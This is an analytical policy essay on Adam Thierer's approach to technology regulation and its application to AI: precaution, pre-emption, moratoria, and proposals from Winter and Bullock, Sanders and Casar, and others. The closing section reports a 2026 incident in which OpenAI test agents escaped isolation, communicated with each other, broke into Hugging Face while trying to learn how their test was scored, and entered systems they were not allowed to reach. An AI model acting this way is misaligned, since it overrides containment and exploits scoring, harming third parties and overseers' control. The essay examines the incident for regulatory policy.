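The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the risk stays at 1% every time, and people may learn to reduce it. A bigger problem is that nobody has measured the chance of global ruin from genetically modified crops. If a possibility that nobody can measure is enough for a ban, innovators again face a demand they can hardly meet. Refusing a technology could also lead to ruin if, for instance, that technology would have stopped a deadly pandemic. Still, Thierer cannot answer Taleb by praising trial and error, and he concedes much of Taleb's point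 by accepting the ban on private uranium.

Evidence can also come too late when the harm is far from ruinous. David Collingridge described this problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, governments can easily change its course, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Scott Peppet similarly predicted that connected devices would become harder to regulate over time. Thierer quotes the prediction and calls it precautionary thinking, but does not show that it is wrong.

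Larouche and Yu use the term "risk creep" for a series of innovations that gradually become more dangerous while governments keep treating them as harmless. They think something like this happened with social networks. In their account, policymakers began to revise their views only after social networks had created serious risks to privacy, children and political life. By then, the permissive approach was so well established that it was hard to abandon.

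Collingridge wanted governments to favour decisions they could easily reverse, rather than ban technologies until they understood every effect. This fits well with Thierer's preference for small experiments and competing products. But keeping decisions reversible may also require some early rules, because a successful company often profits from making its product hard to leave.

Andy Stirling, a professor of science and technology policy at the University of Sussex, also sees precaution as a way of making decisions when experts cannot assign reliable probabilities, not as prohibition. He says governments should compare alternatives, consult a wider range of people and look for gaps in their knowledge. They might then choose monitoring, a staged trial or a warning label instead of a ban. Thierer's complaint that precaution would stop all progress does not apply to this version, though he could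 still object that long inquiries delay good products and that small companies cannot afford to wait. The two disagree more deeply about when to start, since Thierer's four-step test begins with evidence of harm and Stirling would investigate partly because evidence is missing.

### Lost benefits and missing evidence

Thierer mainly replies to the case for precaution by pointing to drawbacks that are easy to overlook. Edith Ramirez, then head of the FTC, said that nobody can misuse information that companies never collect. Thierer answers that such information can't lead to useful discoveries either. He adds that a cautious family gives up the benefits of a technology only for itself, while a government ban takes them away from everyone.

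Medicine provides stronger evidence than wearable devices do. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that American drug regulation could increase deaths by delaying new treatments and making them more expensive to develop. Larouche and Yu reply that separating good inventions from bad ones burdens society either way, whether through testing beforehand or through injuries and lawsuits later. They are right, but patients can still die while waiting for a drug that works.

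Thierer also objects to worst-case reasoning, arguing that if people base policy on their worst fears, the best outcomes will never happen. This is a good criticism of a regulator who considers only the worst case, but it doesn't justify ignoring the worst case. In the earlier example, the chance of no accident in a given year is 99%, but the expected harm is still $100 million. A company or government that planned only for the most likely outcome would treat that harm as zero.

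Lost benefits can be as hypothetical as future harms. Thierer admits that nobody yet knows how much data wearable cameras will collect or who will see it, and says it is "equally unclear" what good uses people will find for them. He therefore needs a reason to demand evidence only of harms. The reason he gives in "Technopanics" is that new technologies almost always make people safer, healthier and smarter. That is a sensible starting point for a fitness tracker, but much less reassuring about a technology that could fail in a way no earlier one has.

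Some of the disagreement would disappear if governments could change their rules more easily. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends periodic review and updating as the normal approach to new technologies, which is close to Thierer's demand that rules expire unless someone can justify them. For extreme risks, however, it recommends that governments work through possible disasters before there is any sign of one. Thierer might well regard such scenarios as "merely hypothetical" fears.

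The remaining dispute is over what counts as evidence and when it could arrive. Thierer asks for evidence of a risk, not an actual disaster, so a laboratory test or a near miss might satisfy him. Governments restricted uranium before any private owner had built a nuclear bomb, because physics and the wartime bombings had already shown what it could do. Other dangers may come without such warning. In "Technopanics", Thierer approvingly quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who expects that the most important consequences of new technologies, good and bad, "won't be visible for generations". If Kelly is right, a rule that requires an immediate threat before governments act would miss many of the most important harms.

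## The approach applied to artificial intelligence

In April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Thierer published *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how society could govern AI with little new regulation. Thierer (2023) wants to reduce the risks of AI rather than eliminate them, which he considers unrealistic. He keeps most of his layers but rearranges them.

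Thierer now puts voluntary work by developers and professional bodies first. He points to organisations that write best practices, audit algorithms and assess whom a system might harm. He calls such efforts "soft law", meaning norms that guide companies without legal force. Existing law, including consumer protection and product recalls, is the backstop. The government also has a role in bringing the parties together, and Thierer suggests a standing working group under two Commerce Department agencies. One of them, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), publishes voluntary guidance on AI risk.

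Thierer gives users a much smaller role in managing the risks of AI than in his work on privacy. He still wants the government to support digital literacy, but now partly because it "can help lessen public fears" about the technology, whereas in 2013 the lessons were supposed to help people protect themselves. His executive summary mentions no protective tools for users. That is probably realistic, since loan applicants can't install anything to correct the algorithm a bank uses to judge them. But it leaves the approach depending mostly on companies and courts.

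Thierer, in *Comments of the R Street Institute* (2023), urged the Commerce Department to encourage audits without requiring them. He argues that an accountant can check whether a ledger adds up, but people disagree about what makes an algorithm fair. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI, supports this point, counting at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible. The argument is weaker when the question is whether a model can break into a computer network, because testers can give it a network to attack.

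Thierer also worries about cost, citing a European Commission estimate that the EU's AI Act would cost a business roughly $193,000 to $330,000 initially and $71,400 a year after that. Those sums could put a start-up out of business, but they are tiny for a company that spends billions of dollars on training models.

### From existing law to a moratorium

In March 2024 Thierer told a House subcommittee that AI policy should focus on what AI systems do, not on how developers build them. He wanted each agency to use its existing powers in its own sector. In May 2025 he listed the laws he had in mind, including consumer protection, civil rights and product liability law. He quoted the Massachusetts attorney general's office, which had said that such state laws apply to AI as they do to anything else.

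One of Thierer's 2024 recommendations would limit lawsuits, which are one of the main remedies he offers in place of regulation. Section 230, the 1996 immunity for online platforms, may or may not cover text that an AI system generates. Thierer said that Congress should ideally extend it to AI, to spare developers many lawsuits. If a chatbot gave someone dangerous advice, an extended Section 230 might leave that person with nobody to sue.

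By 2025, Thierer's main concern was state AI laws. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025), he asked Congress to pre-empt (override with federal law) those that interfere with national commerce. Failing that, he wanted a "learning period moratorium" on certain new AI rules at every level of government, with existing laws still in force. The moratorium would give small companies and open-source developers room to grow and policymakers time to find out which problems needed regulation.

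That May, a House committee put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill. Under the wording in the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, no state could "enforce any law or regulation" on AI models, which would have blocked new rules and suspended AI laws that states had already passed. In the article, a state senator complained that Congress itself had done almost nothing about the risks. Researchers at New York University made a similar objection in The Washington Post's *A Dangerous Plan to 'Win' the AI Race is Circulating*. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

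President Trump called that month for one federal standard to override state laws. In December 2025 he signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot repeal them. According to LawAI, state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. Thierer usually cites the number of bills, which exaggerates the problem because most of them fail. Still, nearly 150 new laws in a year is a lot for a small company to follow.

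In September 2025 Thierer (2025) told another House subcommittee what pre-emption should cover:

- **Advanced models:** States would not regulate the most advanced models or the companies that build them. NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would oversee their safety, and Congress could give both more authority and money.
- **Discrimination:** States could not demand audits or impact assessments in advance, but could punish harmful uses afterwards under general laws.
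- **Local matters:** States would still decide how their own police, schools and election officials use AI.

He added that Congress could consider "light-touch" federal rules, such as transparency requirements or tailored liability. Where states kept primary responsibility, perhaps on child safety, he wanted them to consider education and training before regulation, which retains part of his earlier ordering of responses.

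### Does a moratorium follow from the layers?

Pre-emption determines which level of government makes a rule, and a federal rule could be stricter than most state rules. Adopting a moratorium means deciding in advance that no new rule of a certain kind will be justified while it lasts. Under Thierer's usual test, policymakers look for evidence of harm, try milder remedies and regulate if those fail. States under a ten-year moratorium could find that evidence and still be unable to act on it. The proposal goes beyond his layered approach because it bars the later layers before anyone knows how well the earlier ones work.

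Thierer could answer that existing law stays in force and that policymakers would use the time to learn. But companies hold most of the information about their models, so a state that cannot require them to report accidents may not learn much.

A moratorium also stops legislators from experimenting, although Thierer defends experiments by inventors. He replies that when California regulates an AI company, businesses across the country end up following California's rules. That is a fair point about the most advanced models, which companies sell everywhere, but a weaker one about a law on how local employers use hiring software.

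Thierer's two precedents are weaker than they look. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 restricted taxes, not safety rules, and Congress made it permanent in 2016, so a temporary pause can continue after the need for a learning period has ended. A 2004 law limits federal safety rules to protect people aboard commercial spacecraft, but those people must first give informed consent. Regulators still license launches to protect everyone on the ground, and can restrict a design after it has caused, or nearly caused, a serious injury. The House moratorium had no such exception, and most people AI might harm have not agreed to the risk.

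### Thierer's positions in 2026

In June 2026 the federal government used its export-control powers against a model made by Anthropic. Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute condemned the move in comments that appear in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026). They wrote that even people who disagreed with Anthropic about regulation had nothing to celebrate, and argued that companies would delay new models if officials could intervene without explaining why.

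Export controls are existing law, so the episode complicates Thierer's preference for using existing powers before creating new ones. Existing powers can be broad and vague. A new statute that specified when the government may stop a release, and required it to give reasons, might give companies more certainty than they have now.

In September Thierer addressed Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill that would ban superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules and a process for reviewing models. In a statement from his office, Sen. Bernie Sanders said that AI companies themselves admit the technology is escaping their control.

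Thierer and his colleague Nicholas Thielman attacked the bill in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). They objected to its open-ended pause, new cabinet department and prison sentences of up to 20 years. They also saw a contradiction, since Sanders had earlier proposed paying for public programmes out of AI profits, which a pause would reduce. But a person can want to share the profits from most AI and still think one kind too dangerous to build.

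The bill's definition of "superintelligence" is a bigger problem. The term usually refers to systems far beyond human ability, but the bill would also cover systems that only match it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that on the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, a model the company's president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence. The ban might therefore apply to products already on sale.

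Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. In the R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), Thierer predicts investigations and subpoenas rather than a comprehensive federal law. He expects states to pass more rules on chatbots, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing, and to start regulating robots. Londono (2026) is more hopeful. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, he argues that Congress has a reason to pass something modest because Trump can veto strict legislation. If Thierer is right, the United States will not get the federal licensing he fears or the pre-emption of state laws he wants.

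### Catastrophic risk

In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) wants to reserve the word "existential" for threats to the survival of humanity. He rejects bans and pauses on AI development, mainly because many countries would refuse to join while their rivals advanced. He also argues that regulation could create existential risks of its own, for instance by depriving society of technologies that reduce other dangers. On his blog, he called the danger from powerful AI hypothetical but government control over computing a "very real existential risk". But in an April 2023 article, he wrote that enthusiasts for fast AI development sometimes dismiss legitimate concerns too casually.

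Thierer allows for precaution in a few cases. In the 2023 study, he accepts that it may be necessary for specific uses of AI, such as pervasive automated policing with facial recognition. In a draft chapter, *Existential Risks & Global Governance Issues around AI & Robotics*, he also accepts that countries may have to act alone or in pairs when threats to national security are "clearer and more immediate".

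These exceptions do not fit his general threshold very well. Elsewhere he allows precaution against immediate, irreversible or catastrophic risks, so a catastrophic risk should qualify even if it is not immediate. On AI, he also wants the threat to be clear and close. Yet his example of facial recognition need not be catastrophic. He seems to accept precaution more readily against dangers from government than against dangers from the technology itself.

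Thierer's argument about other countries concerns whether a ban would work, so it cannot show that the danger is small. It also has little bearing on less burdensome domestic measures. For example, an American rule requiring companies to report serious accidents would be useful even if China had no such rule.

### Objections and alternatives

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, name Thierer as a leading advocate of leaving AI to the market. They share some of his views, for example that excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably cost hundreds of thousands of lives, because people breathed pollution that nuclear plants could have prevented. But they argue that his position usually depends on doubting that AI will become extremely powerful. Hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons, and AI with comparable military uses would also need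 some regulation.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect because they have no everyday use, while the same AI model can write software and help plan an attack. The argument about timing is stronger. A government needs years to hire experts, set up secure testing and learn how to handle confidential information. If it waits until the danger is obvious, it may regulate late and badly.

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid strict rules for now but spend heavily on preparation. Companies would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive information privately, and the law would protect employees who warned officials about serious dangers. Independent auditors would later check whether companies followed their own plans. The Biden administration proposed a similar reporting rule, which would have required about five companies to send an e-mail every few months. The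 government abandoned it after Trump revoked Biden's order on AI.

Thierer is closer to Winter and Bullock's plan than they suggest. They describe him as limiting government to existing law and voluntary standards. He did oppose Biden's order in 2024, partly because it relied on a 1950s law meant to encourage production, but in 2025 he was open to transparency rules and more authority for CAISI. They would probably disagree more about required audits. Another problem with Winter and Bullock's plan is that a government could collect excellent information and still do nothing with it.

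The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale would go further. In a 2022 paper they proposed "unlawfulness by default", under which some AI developers would have to justify their systems before deploying them, on criteria including security, accuracy and non-discrimination. Thierer replies that this would greatly limit innovation and prevent people from learning by trial and error. The proposal is less extreme than the strong precautionary principle, because developers would not have to prove their systems harmless in every respect. But his worry about delay is reasonable, since a general AI model may have thousands of uses, while a drug company tests a medicine against a particular disease.

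Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill with a similar requirement in September 2025. As the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reports, it would make developers of advanced AI submit their models to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment. The main proposals ask very different things of companies:

| Proposal | What companies would have to do |
|---|---|
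| Thierer, 2025 | Obey existing law and perhaps some light federal rules |
| Winter and Bullock | Publish safety policies, report to the government and later accept audits |
| Malgieri and Pasquale | Justify certain systems before deploying them |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Get federal approval before deploying advanced models |
| Sanders and Casar | Pause advanced development until a regulator sets rules, and never build superintelligence |

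Another objection concerns the laws Thierer relies on. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) compare American technology policy to software that programmers keep patching instead of rebuilding. They argue that each time the government stretches a law written for another industry, the next problem becomes harder to solve. They want Congress to create an expert agency.

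A defender of Thierer could answer that laws written for one technology also become outdated quickly. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. They conclude that a regulator should be able to update such definitions, which is an argument for an agency rather than against regulation.

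### A test case: the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a company test of hacking ability. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* adds that OpenAI later admitted to other incidents, in which its agents leaked 53 ChatGPT users' images and entered a non-public Australian government health portal. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

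The following application of Thierer's layers to the case is not his own. User education could have done almost nothing, because Hugging Face's customers played no part in OpenAI's test and lessons about passwords or privacy settings would not have contained the agents.

Protective tools, such as stronger access controls or better intrusion-detection software, might have stopped the attack on Hugging Face or limited the damage. Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses before an attacker does. But relying on such tools makes every possible target pay to protect itself from a test that one company chose to run, and a small organisation might have little chance against hundreds of agents.

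OpenAI's own safeguards could have helped the most. The company designed the test and controlled the computers, so it could have cut the agents off from outside networks more securely, monitored their messages and stopped the test at the first sign of trouble. It also had good commercial reasons to avoid a scandal. OpenAI had scored highest in the study of voluntary commitments to the White House, but that score was based on published evidence and did not guarantee that the company would keep its agents contained.

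Litigation has some chance of working here because the victim and the company responsible are both known, and OpenAI can afford to pay for the damage. Criminal hacking laws may be less useful because they usually require intent, and OpenAI apparently did not intend the break-in. If California is relying on general laws, its suit is the kind of remedy Thierer recommends, and a moratorium on AI-specific rules would not have blocked it. A large penalty could make other companies more careful, but it could not undo the harm if agents in a later test shut down a hospital.

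Rules set in advance would have helped only if they applied to tests inside the company. LawAI describes the models in these incidents as unreleased, so a licence required only before deployment would have come too late. The rules could have required OpenAI to keep agents with hacking abilities off outside networks, have independent engineers check the isolation, and be able to shut the test down at once. Regulators would have needed to foresee that agents might escape a hacking test, but not that they would communicate. Even with such rules, an inspector might have wrongly believed, as OpenAI did, that the agents were isolated.

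California already had a weaker rule, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. It did not prevent the break-in, though reports of one incident may help prevent the next. At an event about the incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said that companies' voluntary reports had proven insufficient and called for mandatory reporting backed by investigations.

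The case also exposes a weakness in Thierer's plan for pre-emption, which would let states punish harmful uses of AI but keep them from regulating the development of advanced models. The harm at Hugging Face came from development, before any customer had used the product. Under his plan, NIST and CAISI would have to prevent the next such accident. If Congress displaced state rules without giving those bodies real powers, no regulator could require a company to contain its tests. A narrow federal rule requiring containment might meet Thierer's conditions, since the harm is no longer hypothetical and users could not have stopped it.
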